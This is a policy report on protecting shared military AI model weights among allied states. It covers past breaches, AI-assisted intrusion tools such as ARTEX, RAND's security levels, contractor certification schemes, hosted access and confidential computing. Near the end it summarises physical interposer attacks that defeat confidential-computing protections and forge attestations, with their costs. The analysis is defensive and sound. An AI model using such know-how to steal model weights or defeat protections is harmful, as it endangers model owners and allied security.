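Intruders took hundreds of classified NATO documents from Portugal's military headquarters, the Armed Forces General Staff, and American intelligence found them for sale on the dark web. The United States told Prime Minister António Costa through its embassy in August 2022, according to Portugal Resident's *Hundreds of NATO documents sent to Portugal discovered for sale*, which relied on the newspaper *Diário de Notícias*. Proto Thema reported that Portuguese prosecutors later confirmed they had opened an inquiry. The cause appears to have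 been a lapse in procedure. CPO Magazine's *NATO Documents Stolen in Breach of Portuguese Armed Forces* reported that files that should have been on isolated machines were reachable from the internet.

The documents belonged to the alliance and leaked through one member, which is consistent with the argument. But whoever offered the secret papers for sale may be a criminal who came across a poorly secured system and never compared NATO's members to find the weakest. A partner with poor defences is at risk even from thieves who are not looking for the model and discover its value only after stealing it.

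Much more is public about the breach in Japan, thanks to a Washington Post investigation that Stars and Stripes (2023) republished. In autumn 2020 the US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered that Chinese military hackers had got into Japan's classified defence networks. Former American officials said that the hackers had deep, persistent access and were apparently after anything available, including plans, capabilities and assessments of military shortcomings. How the hackers got in is not publicly known. Rappler reported that, after the story appeared, Japan's government said it could not confirm that any security information had leaked.

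The head of the NSA and a senior White House official flew to Tokyo to warn the defence minister, but the hackers were still in Japanese networks in early 2021. US Cyber Command offered to send a team to assess the damage and remove the malware. Japanese officials were uncomfortable with a foreign military on their networks, and they had reason to be, since WikiLeaks had revealed in 2015 that the NSA had spied on 35 Japanese targets. The two governments agreed that Japanese companies would look for weaknesses and an American team would review the results. In autumn 2021 US officials received new information that Japan had made little progress, and Anne Neuberger, a White House cyber official, led another delegation to Tokyo that November. She had to protect American sources, so she could not say outright how the United States knew about the breach.

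Japan then announced a large increase in security spending, to about $7 billion over five years, and a fourfold expansion of its military cyber force, to 4,000 people. Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, had indicated that more advanced data-sharing could slow if Japan did not secure its networks better. In public, the Pentagon still said it was "confident" about sharing intelligence with Japan, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. The threat to share less gives a weak partner its own reason to invest in security, which slowly corrects part of the imbalance in the $5 million example.

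The Japanese case is weaker evidence that attackers target a weak partner to reach its allies' secrets. China has many reasons to spy on Japan, and the hackers may have wanted Japan's plans for their own sake. The case is better evidence of what happens after a breach, because in Japan, as in Australia and Portugal, someone outside the organisation first noticed the intrusion or the stolen files. A partner that cannot keep intruders out often cannot detect them either, so the other partners could go on relying on a stolen model for months. Any similar breaches that nobody happened to notice would be missing from the record.

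No theft has been confirmed in the investigation of Indonesian engineers working on South Korea's KF-21 fighter, though it is often cited alongside these cases. Indonesia was paying part of the development cost and had staff at the manufacturer, Korea Aerospace Industries. Daum's *Police to investigate Indonesian engineer for suspected jetfighter tech theft* reported that South Korea's arms procurement agency had accused one of these engineers in 2024 of trying to leave with classified data on a USB device. According to Kim's *KF-21 Data Leak Investigation Concludes Without Prosecution*, the inquiry grew to cover five engineers, and prosecutors decided not to indict them.

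Asia Business Daily reported that some of the five were cleared and others received suspended indictments. A suspended indictment means that prosecutors chose not to bring charges, but not necessarily that they found the suspicion groundless. The Aviationist (2026) wrote that investigators had ruled out any theft of classified data. If the accusation had been true, the thief would have been a partner seeking more than the agreement gave it, and better defences against outside hackers would not have stopped the theft.

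### Losses from the strongest members

The United States has some of the best cyber defences in any alliance, but it has still lost many secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large archive of classified documents. Many of them came from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, so Britain lost secrets through its strongest ally. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. Both men had legitimate access to the systems they copied from, so neither needed a badly defended network.

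Outsiders also broke into American systems. The Post's article, as carried by Stars and Stripes, reports that Russian hackers used the "SolarWinds" operation to plant malicious code and steal information from several major US government agencies, and that the NSA's own top-secret hacking tools had become public. SolarWinds came to light in the same period as the breach in Japan, and Neuberger spent much of her first year in the job dealing with it and other attacks. This probably delayed American help to Japan. An American defence official told the Post that Washington could not hold Japan to a standard the United States itself could not meet.

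These losses fit the formula once *pᵢ* includes how often attackers try. A holder that faces one serious attempt a year, with a 20% chance of success, has an annual risk of 20%. A better-defended holder that faces ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, has an annual risk of about 18%. The United States holds more secrets than its allies and attracts more attempts. It also employs more people with access, any of whom could copy a file. The holder most likely to leak may therefore be the one with the most staff and the most attempts against it, even if it would score highest in a security inspection.

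If six organisations hold the same model weights, a thief who wants them has less reason to attack the United States first, because the thief can skip the organisation with the best guards. Snowden and the SolarWinds hackers, by contrast, took material that was often available nowhere else. The weakest-link argument is therefore more convincing for a widely copied model than for secrets in general, though past cases are not a direct test of this because nearly all of them concern documents.

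### Whether anyone has stolen a military model

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a trained model from an allied military project. The public accounts of the breaches in Australia, Portugal and Japan describe documents, designs and plans, and do not mention model weights.

This is only weak evidence that such thefts do not happen. Few allied models were in service when those breaches occurred, so there was little to steal. A government that discovered a theft would also have good reason to keep quiet, because announcing it would tell the thief that the file was genuine and that the owner had noticed. A stolen model might also be hard to spot among the other stolen data. The 30 gigabytes taken from the Australian company could have held 600 copies of a 50-megabyte classifier.

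Commercial models offer some indirect evidence. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers (cited in Khaleej Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. Such a finding does not show that anyone has taken a model. But these companies spend heavily on guarding their weights, and a subcontractor with 50 staff is unlikely to do better.

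### What AI-assisted intrusion changes

Attackers now use AI to find flaws and to carry out the steps of an intrusion. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a statement dated 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that frontier AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. They said that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Their advice was mostly familiar: to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported equipment and limit who has access.

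The statement contained no measurements, but a run of intrusions in the following months gave it some support. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reported that Canada's foreign ministry discovered on 25 November that someone had broken into its online export permit system. Officials said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. Officials did not say at first whether anything was missing, but later confirmed that data had been stolen, with about 125,000 documents affected, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026). Canadian exporters need permits for many military goods, so the files could help a spy work out which small companies supply which foreign defence programmes and choose a weak holder to target.

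Britain's prime minister said that AI tools had enabled an attack on the welfare and pensions department, and the European Commission reported an AI-assisted attack that it had first detected in October. In the United States, the New York Times reported on 4 December that hackers with ties to China were suspected of using an AI tool called ARTEX to break into several agencies' systems. The evidence for this is weaker than the headlines suggest. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reported that the FBI, in its public alert, did not connect ARTEX to the government breaches or attribute them to China. It added that the CIA system involved was an unclassified system for analysing public information, and that an official said no classified material was affected. China denied responsibility.

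The FBI's alert, which gives more detail about the tool than about these intrusions, describes ARTEX as open-source software that automates stages of an intrusion, from exploring a network to taking data out. In some cases intruders gained administrator privileges in under three hours. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Microsoft separately reported that a China-aligned group had used the tool against hundreds of organisations. The defence industry is among the likely targets. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Google had found an AI hacking tool in use against that sector.

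For a shared model, the most important change may be that attackers no longer have to choose among its holders. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said that automated tools can link the stages of an attack and repeat them across many targets. In the earlier example of 32 equally careful holders, an attack on any one of them has a 2% chance of success, so an attacker with enough skilled people for one operation has a 2% chance of getting the model. If software lets the same people attack all 32, and the attempts are independent, the chance rises to 48%, even though the tool is no better than a person at breaking into any single network. Automation therefore increases the risk from every extra copy and reduces the protection that a holder gets from being a less tempting target than its neighbour.

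AI probably also makes each attempt more likely to succeed, though not equally against every target. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, interviewed in Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, expected large companies to be better prepared and small and medium-sized ones that had invested too little to be "sitting ducks". If AI doubled the risk only at the weak member of the five-holder group, from 20% to 40%, the chance of losing the model would rise from 26% to 45%. If it doubled everyone's risk, the chance would be 49%, with most of the increase still coming from the weak partner.

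In a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms, many said breaches had risen by between 30% and 100% over a year, according to BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks*. Some of these firms sell protection against such attacks, and the rise does not prove that AI caused all the extra breaches. It is therefore reasonable to plan for a doubling of risk, although that doubling is not an established fact.

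Defenders have the same kind of software. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that NATO's defenders are already using AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems. A partner can benefit only if it has staff who can act on the results, so the gap between strong and weak partners may widen before it narrows. Slow updates are a further handicap for military equipment. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that slow patching is especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles. If a partner takes six months to approve a security update for the ground station that loads a model onto its aircraft, an intruder who needs three hours has plenty of time to use the flaw.

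## One security standard for everyone who holds a copy

A project agreement could require every partner to install security updates within, say, two weeks, and withhold the model from any partner that does not. A common security standard applies the same approach to everything that protects the weights. The partners agree on a minimum, somebody checks each holder against it, and a holder that fails gets no copy until it passes. In the earlier example of five holders, reducing the weak holder's annual risk to the others' 2% would cut the chance of losing the model from 26% to about 10%.

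How high to set the minimum depends on which attackers the partners expect.

### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 study, RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the kind of attacker it should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
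| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; managed encryption keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage on dedicated machines; few access paths, all through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; isolated storage; confidential computing |
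| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; suppliers limited to in-house teams or extremely reliable firms |

SL4 is meant to withstand a leading cyber power's standard operations, and SL5 its top-priority ones. RAND estimated that each of these states can mount more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. Partners therefore have to guess how high a priority their model would be for an enemy.

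SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. An attacker with a probability *b* of getting past each layer has a probability *bᵏ* of getting past all *k* of them. If that attacker beats a single layer one time in three, the chance of beating two layers is 11%, four layers 1.2% and eight layers 0.015%. In practice, layers tend to share weak points, such as an administrator who can switch several of them off. If there is a 1% chance that one person or one flaw opens everything, the risk stays above 1% however many layers the holder adds.

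RAND based the levels on expert interviews, not measured break-ins, and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Reaching SL4 would make a partner safer, but by an unknown amount.

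RAND also warned that a less secure extra copy undoes the protection of the others, so every copy of a file must have the same level of security. A small subcontractor that holds a full copy needs the same protection as a national laboratory that holds one, even though the subcontractor has a fraction of the budget.

### Whether anyone can reach the top

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". It believed that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that developing the missing measures might take around five years. One of these measures was a device that would keep weights inside sealed hardware and let out only the model's answers, much as banks already keep encryption keys in sealed hardware.

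The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists formed to develop a fuller SL5 standard, started publishing draft recommendations in 2025. These are non-binding proposals for AI developers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five-step scale to the design knowledge behind a model and concluded that AI companies could probably start on the first three levels today. The top two might need government help, because they involve shielded buildings, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel. The measures for design knowledge are additional to those for the weights, and an organisation can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its design knowledge.

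Defence ministries start from a better position than the companies RAND had in mind, which sell access to their models over the internet. A sonobuoy model needs no public connection. One SL5 measure is protection equivalent to what the United States requires for its most tightly compartmented Top Secret material, and several governments already run networks of that kind. A national laboratory could therefore have much of SL5 in place now, although even isolated networks suffer leaks. A ground station that has to send new models to aircraft every week is much harder to protect.

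### What contractors have to do now

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Level 2, the middle of its three levels, tests 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171, a document by the US government's standards institute. These include requirements for logins, logs, encryption and staff training. A company that passes confirms every year that it still complies and is reassessed every three years, according to Brillient (2026), a contractor that announced its own Level 2 certificate in November.

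Phase 2 of the scheme was due to make outside assessments compulsory for many contractors from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon paused it on 13 July. A memo of 3 September ordered contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from existing contracts as well as new ones (MeriTalk, *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). Phase 1 continues, and the Pentagon can still demand self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). It also carries out some checks of its own against the NIST document (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). In October a reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but the pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

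For now, most American contractors assess their own security, which is a weak check on the companies that most need one. The Australian aerospace firm that failed to notice an intruder in 2016 could have completed a self-assessment in good faith during the intrusion.

CMMC would not normally govern the weights of a model like the P-8A's. A model trained on classified recordings is very likely to be classified itself, and American contractors who do classified work come under separate rules, which require the government to clear the company and its staff. CMMC applies to the suppliers around the model, who may have installation drawings, interface specifications or an unclassified test version. Protecting that material still matters, since the Australian government said the documents stolen from the aerospace firm were also unclassified.

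Protection has a gap even for unclassified models, because a weights file is protected only if somebody has recognised that it is sensitive and marked it. Contractors already complain about poor marking. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company, said that customers tell her to pass on only what a subcontractor needs, but that nobody can remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing and leave it usable. Removing sensitive information from weights is harder still, because even an expert cannot identify the numbers that came from a secret recording.

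Congress dealt with this gap in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, building on existing schemes such as CMMC. The act's definition of what needs protecting includes the numerical parameters of trained models. Contractors will have to follow the framework only once their contracts include its terms.

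### Other national schemes and NATO's rules

Canada is introducing a scheme with the same structure as CMMC while the United States pauses its own. *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026), a guide by the law firm MLT Aikins, describes three levels. Suppliers assess themselves against 13 controls at Level 1, an accredited body assesses them against 98 at Level 2, and the defence department assesses them against more than 130 at Level 3. Level 1 began to appear in contracts in summer 2026, Level 2 is due from spring 2027, and the rollout continues to spring 2028.

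Britain launched Defence Cyber Certification in 2025. Private bodies licensed by the company IASME assess suppliers against a defence ministry standard with four levels. In Australia, companies join the Defence Industry Security Program at a level that depends on how highly classified their work is. The program's cyber requirements draw on the eight basic measures that the Australian cyber security centre recommended after the 2016 theft. Japan has applied a standard closely modelled on NIST SP 800-171 to defence contracts since 2023, and its defence ministry's acquisition agency can audit contractors.

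NATO's rules, by contrast, protect NATO's classified information wherever it goes. Each member has a national security authority, which clears people and companies for the higher classifications, and other members accept those clearances. Computer systems that handle the information need formal approval, and the NATO Office of Security inspects how members protect it.

| Scheme | Who assesses | What they test | Do allies accept the result? | Are weights named? |
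|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, CMMC Level 2 | The company, with some government checks | 110 requirements for unclassified information | No general agreement | No |
| US, 2026 defence act | For the Pentagon to settle | A framework for AI that it buys | Not settled | Yes |
| UK, Defence Cyber Certification | Licensed private bodies | Ministry standard with four levels | No general agreement | No |
| Australia, Defence Industry Security Program | Department of Defence | Management, staff, buildings and computers | Has accepted some foreign standards as evidence | No |
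| Canada, Levels 1 to 3 | The company, an accredited body or the department | 13, 98 or over 130 controls | No general agreement | No |
| Japan, defence industry standard | Ministry's acquisition agency | Requirements modelled on NIST's | No general agreement | No |
| NATO classified information | National authorities, with NATO inspections | Clearances, storage, approved systems | Yes, within NATO | No |

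No two of these countries appear to accept each other's cyber certificates automatically, so a company that supplies three of them may have to prove much the same thing three times. The obstacle is partly technical. The American, Canadian and Japanese requirements all derive from the same NIST document, but the Pentagon uses the second revision and Canada's standard follows the third, which merges many requirements. Canada's 98 controls are therefore not necessarily weaker than the Pentagon's 110, but someone has to compare the two lists line by line before either country can rely on the other's.

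NATO offers a precedent for letting one country's security check serve all members. Stanciuc (2026), in *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*, reported Amazon's announcement that NATO had approved its cloud services for Restricted work in all member states after an evaluation by a single agency, Spain's CCN. Restricted is the lowest of NATO's four classifications. Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications and information agency, said that about 80% of administrative and operational work is at that level, according to Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* (2026). But current policy does not allow Secret work in a commercial cloud, and a model used to hunt submarines is very unlikely to be only Restricted. Australia is also outside NATO, so the AUKUS countries have to rely on their own security agreements.

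RAND lists NIST SP 800-171 as one of several dozen measures at SL3, a level meant to stop criminals and insiders. A company with a perfect CMMC Level 2 score therefore meets only part of SL3. None of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 limits how many copies of a weights file may exist or how fast data can leave the machine that holds it.

European law does not fill the gap. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 55 requires companies that provide the largest general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cyber protection, and the Act's preamble mentions model theft among the risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act requires extensive cybersecurity measures. These provisions do not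 cover the P-8A model, because it is built for one task and only for military use. If a ministry tunes a large commercial model for its own purposes, the supplier must still protect the original it sells to civilians, but the Act very probably does not cover the ministry's tuned copy.

### Which level each P-8A holder would need

The states with the most reason to steal the P-8A model operate submarines that the allies track, and they have some of the world's best hackers. SL3 is therefore too low for anyone with a full copy. SL4 is a sensible minimum, and SL5 is the right target for any holder that can reach it. The AUKUS governments have not published the levels they use. RAND designed its scale for models of a terabyte or more in data centres, so some of its measures need adapting.

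**National laboratories** have the current weights, many older versions and probably the recordings. They should aim for SL5 and are the most likely to get close. Meeting that standard would slow research, because staff would work in supervised rooms and colleagues from allied countries would have to travel there instead of logging in from home.

**Ground stations** need at least SL4. They cannot be completely isolated if they exchange files with aircraft, and a hardware limit on how much data can leave is little use for a model that may be only 50 megabytes. It would be better to control where files can go, using a device that releases a model only to a listed aircraft, in encrypted form, after two people have approved the transfer.

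RAND's security levels don't fit aircraft well. A P-8A has no guarded server room and may spend the night on a foreign airfield. Guards and a log of everyone who boards would meet part of SL4, but the weights on board also need their own protection in case someone takes the equipment.

**Programme offices** manage budgets, schedules and suppliers. Most of them should not need a copy at all.

Small contractors face the largest changes. Suppose a firm of 50 people adapts the code that runs the model to the aircraft's computer, and wants the weights in its own office. To reach SL2, it would have to remove weights from every laptop, give staff physical login keys and keep qualified security people available at all times. If that means round-the-clock shifts, the firm would need about five people, a tenth of its workforce, although it could hire an outside service instead. For SL3, it would need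 a dedicated machine for the weights, a programme to detect insiders, regular sweeps of the building for hidden devices, and an elite outside team to attack its defences. SL4 adds specialised hardware on every outside connection, audited code in all the firm's equipment, and a security team that can discover flaws nobody else knows about.

A firm of that size will not reach SL4 alone, and trying would be a poor use of its money. It could instead send two engineers to work at the national laboratory. RAND's urgent recommendations for AI companies similarly include keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A strict standard is useful partly because it makes partners consider whether they need a copy.

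### What a certificate proves

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September that compliance amounts to "a point in time check", MeriTalk reported. With assessments three years apart, for example, a fault that appears at a random time stays open for 18 months on average if nobody looks for it before the next assessment.

Checking more often would find faults sooner. With a check every three months, the average fault would go undetected for about six weeks. Software can do much of this work continuously. According to Computertrends, Browne described agents that compare NATO's systems with its written rules and can also run on isolated networks. RAND's SL3 similarly includes frequent comparison of the system with a clean reference copy. Such checks find missing updates and accounts that should have been closed, but not an engineer who has taken a bribe, so a standard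 also needs vetting and realistic attack tests.

An advantage of certification is that it changes how states decide what to spend on security. A state that signs an agreement to keep its contractors certified can no longer weigh only its own losses, because it would lose access to the model if it fell behind.

### Who pays

The Pentagon justified its pause partly by citing US Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 with an outside assessor, or about $388,600 with a self-assessment. Other evidence suggests that costs vary widely. MeriTalk reported that Lyndon Lattie, whose company SmartCert has five people, told the November hearing about a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs. That is about a third of the estimate for certification with an outside assessor, but still nearly $40,000 for each person in the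 company.

According to the official figures, self-assessment saves companies only about a third of the cost. Most of the money appears to go on the security work and paperwork, which are still required. The pause therefore removes the independent check, while small firms still pay most of the cost.

There are also too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were around 100 and that experts wanted thousands. When the Pentagon issued the CMMC rule in 2024, it expected more than 76,000 companies to need an outside assessment at Level 2. If each company needs one every three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete about 250 a year, or one every working day.

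Strict rules can also drive useful suppliers away. Giddens warned the same hearing that the United States could lose specialised manufacturing, such as heat treatment, if the few firms that do it cannot comply. A multinational project might lose a small state's recordings of a strait that no other partner patrols.

The sums look much smaller if partners pay for one another's security. If a project has 20 small contractors and pays the full $593,800 for each of them every three years, the total is about $4 million a year. In the earlier example, halving the weak partner's risk was worth $46 million a year to the group. This comparison makes certification look better than it is, because a CMMC certificate would not by itself halve anybody's risk and SL4 would cost far more, but the gap between the two figures leaves a wide margin for error.

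Small-scale help already exists. The US National Security Agency gives small and medium-sized defence contractors a free service that blocks connections to known malicious sites, according to Verna's *The CMMC Phase II Suspension*, a blog post from Akamai, which supplies the service. At the hearing, Lattie and another business owner proposed shared secure environments, where suppliers could work on sensitive files without building their own systems to store them. A shared environment is a more attractive target, and a single breach could expose everyone's work. But if every supplier would otherwise hold a copy of a model, it is safer to keep the model in one well-guarded environment than to spread it across 20 poorly guarded systems.

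NATO has sharply increased its spending on cyber defence, but the money pays to defend NATO's own systems. It does not fund this kind of help, so a contractor in a member state does not benefit directly. Browne said that annual spending had risen about tenfold, to between tens of millions and nearly hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يعيد «الناتو» تشكيل بنيته الرقمية لمواكبة الذكاء الاصطناعي والتهديدات السيبرانية؟* (2026). He did not give an exact figure or the period of the increase. By comparison, the agency spends more than $2 billion a year on technology of all kinds, according to ECO's *Agência digital da NATO subiu despesa com tecnologia em 30%* (2026).

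Members' own budgets are a more promising source. Members have pledged to spend 1.5% of national income by 2035 on wider defence measures, which include cybersecurity, according to ERR's *Rutte* (2026). For a country with an economy of $40 billion, that would be $600 million a year. The pledge also covers protecting pipelines and strengthening roads and bridges for heavy military vehicles, so contractors' networks may not get a share.

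### Inspecting an ally

Even a generous ally may refuse to let foreigners inspect its secret networks. An inspector who finds a network's weaknesses also learns how to break into it, and allies do spy on one another.

After the 2020 breach, Japan reached a compromise in which its own companies carried out a search and Americans reviewed it. This failed to produce quick repairs, but the basic idea is sound. A government can use its own inspectors and show partners the findings, provided the agreement also sets deadlines for repairs and lets partners confirm that they were made. NATO's inspections are another model, since members already accept visits from an alliance office to check how they protect NATO's secrets.

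The partners can also limit what inspectors need to see. If each state keeps the shared model on separate machines with no connection to its other secret networks, a joint team can examine those machines thoroughly and see nothing else. This requires each state to buy and staff a small extra network, and to move files to it by hand or through a guarded link. The partners need to inspect one another's facilities, including American ones, because the United States has lost many secrets and the others have as much reason to worry about its copy as it has to worry about theirs. A state that refuses inspection even of a separate network could still receive the model's outputs without holding a copy of its weights.

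## Letting partners use a model without holding a copy

A partner with no copy of the weights cannot lose them, however poor its defences. In the earlier example of five holders, the annual chance of losing the model was 26%. If one of the four strong holders kept the only copy and the other partners used it remotely, the chance would fall to 2%, provided that an intruder could not reach the host's network through theirs.

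A partner can use a model it does not hold through hosted access or through confidential computing, in which the partner runs an encrypted copy on its own protected hardware. The two sides can also use cryptography to compute an answer together while each keeps its own data secret.

### Hosted access from one site

When a patrol aircraft lands at a partner's base and an analyst there wants to use the model to classify a recording, the analyst logs in and sends the recording to the host over an encrypted connection. A gateway at the host checks whether the analyst may use the model and how many queries the base has sent that day. It then passes the recording to a server that holds the weights in memory, which returns a label and a probability. An intruder who steals the analyst's login can query the model and could use many of its outputs to train an imitation, but the host can cancel the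 login in seconds.

The most prominent current example is NATO's use of OpenAI's commercial models. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* reported that OpenAI announced on 17 November 2026, at a NATO technology conference in Izmir, Turkey, that it was supplying the alliance with cyber security tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* explained that NATO's core institutions get access to models from its Daybreak programme through the NATO Communications and Information Agency. Staff use them to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm vulnerabilities and test fixes. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both inputs and outputs.

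OpenAI's statement does not give the location of the servers. It refers to "access" and gives an amount in tokens, which strongly suggests that OpenAI or a cloud company runs the models and NATO has no weights, but this wording would also fit a dedicated installation at a NATO site. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* described two levels of access. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations access to specialised cyber models, which OpenAI provides as a managed service because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI's statement does not specify which level NATO has.

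If OpenAI hosts the models, a breach at a NATO member would not expose the model weights, but NATO has to send its own material to OpenAI. At about four characters per token, 300 billion tokens a month is 1.2 terabytes of text, although much of it may be the same text sent repeatedly. Some of it presumably describes flaws that NATO has not yet fixed. If the models run in a commercial cloud, NATO's ban on Secret work there should keep its most sensitive networks from using them.

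Hosted models can be useful to people who never hold them. According to OpenAI, a November report by two European Union cyber bodies described a review that used models from OpenAI and others to look for flaws in 27 software projects. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine.

A sonobuoy model is harder to host because the aircraft collects so much sound. At CD sampling rate, one buoy produces 0.7 megabits a second and 30 buoys produce 21, which is a heavy load for a satellite link. The crew could send short extracts instead. Delay is a minor problem, because a submarine at five knots moves only about a metre and a half in the 0.6 seconds a signal might take to reach the host through a high satellite and return. But if an enemy jams the link, the crew loses the model. Hosted access therefore suits analysts ashore much better than crews in flight.

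The host's machines also need strong protection. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights from thieves, describes weights as an unusually stable target because servers load them into the graphics processor's memory at start-up, leave them there for as long as the service runs and read them in a predictable order. It considers attacks from other tenants' compromised virtual machines, from a malicious graphics processor on the same internal network, and from someone in the building. A defence project can avoid the danger from other tenants by using its own servers, but it still has to guard the building and the equipment it buys.

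### Confidential computing on the partner's own machines

Some partners cannot depend on a communications link, and others do not want to send their recordings abroad. Confidential computing lets them run the model locally. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how two products do this together on recent equipment. Intel's TDX creates a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer running inside the physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the physical computer's operating system never has. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to the graphics processor and encrypts the links that carry data to it.

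A typical delivery goes like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a key *K* and sends the partner the file, which is useless without the key.
2. The partner starts a confidential virtual machine. As the approved software loads, the processor computes its hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the software.
3. The owner sends a random number. The processor answers with an attestation, a signed report of what software it is running.
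4. The owner checks the report, and a separate one from the graphics processor.
5. If both are in order, the owner sends *K* in a form that only this virtual machine can decrypt.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and runs the model in protected memory. The partner's staff send inputs and read answers.

The report in step 3 has roughly this form:

report = Sign(*h*, *v*, *n*, *e*)

Here *h* is the hash, *v* is the version of the processor's firmware (its built-in software), *n* is the owner's random number, and *e* is a public encryption key that the virtual machine has just created. The owner checks that the signature traces back to the processor's maker, that *h* matches the approved software, and that *v* is recent. The number *n* stops anyone from reusing an old report. The owner then encrypts *K* with *e*.

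The method slows the model only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced language models' output speed on Nvidia's H100 processors by 4% to 8%. The machine needs to contact the owner only when it starts, so it can keep running if communications are lost later. The owner can let the machine keep the key across restarts, but then loses an easy way to withdraw the model.

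An attestation identifies the software, but the owner still has to make sure the software is safe. If the approved program contains a maintenance command that writes the weights to an ordinary disk, the attestation will be valid and the partner will still be able to copy the model.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

Researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing in autumn 2025 and another in September 2026. All four use an interposer, a small circuit board that goes between a server's memory module and its slot.

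| Attack | Access needed | Cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Motherboard | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap (2025) | Motherboard and the server's software | Under $1,000 | The key that an Intel SGX machine uses for attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Motherboard and the core of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
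| DDRop (2026) | Brief access to the motherboard, and control of the server's software | Under $200 | Full control of protected virtual machines on Intel TDX, and forged attestations; less on AMD |

SGX is an Intel product that protects a single program, while TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, protect whole virtual machines. The first two attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. Anyone could build the WireTap device from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Extracting the key took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) wrote in *TEE.fail* that previous work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and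 used parts.

The 2025 attacks exploit a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext, meaning the scrambled data in the memory module, depends only on the key *k*, the address *a* and the data *d*:

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *d*)

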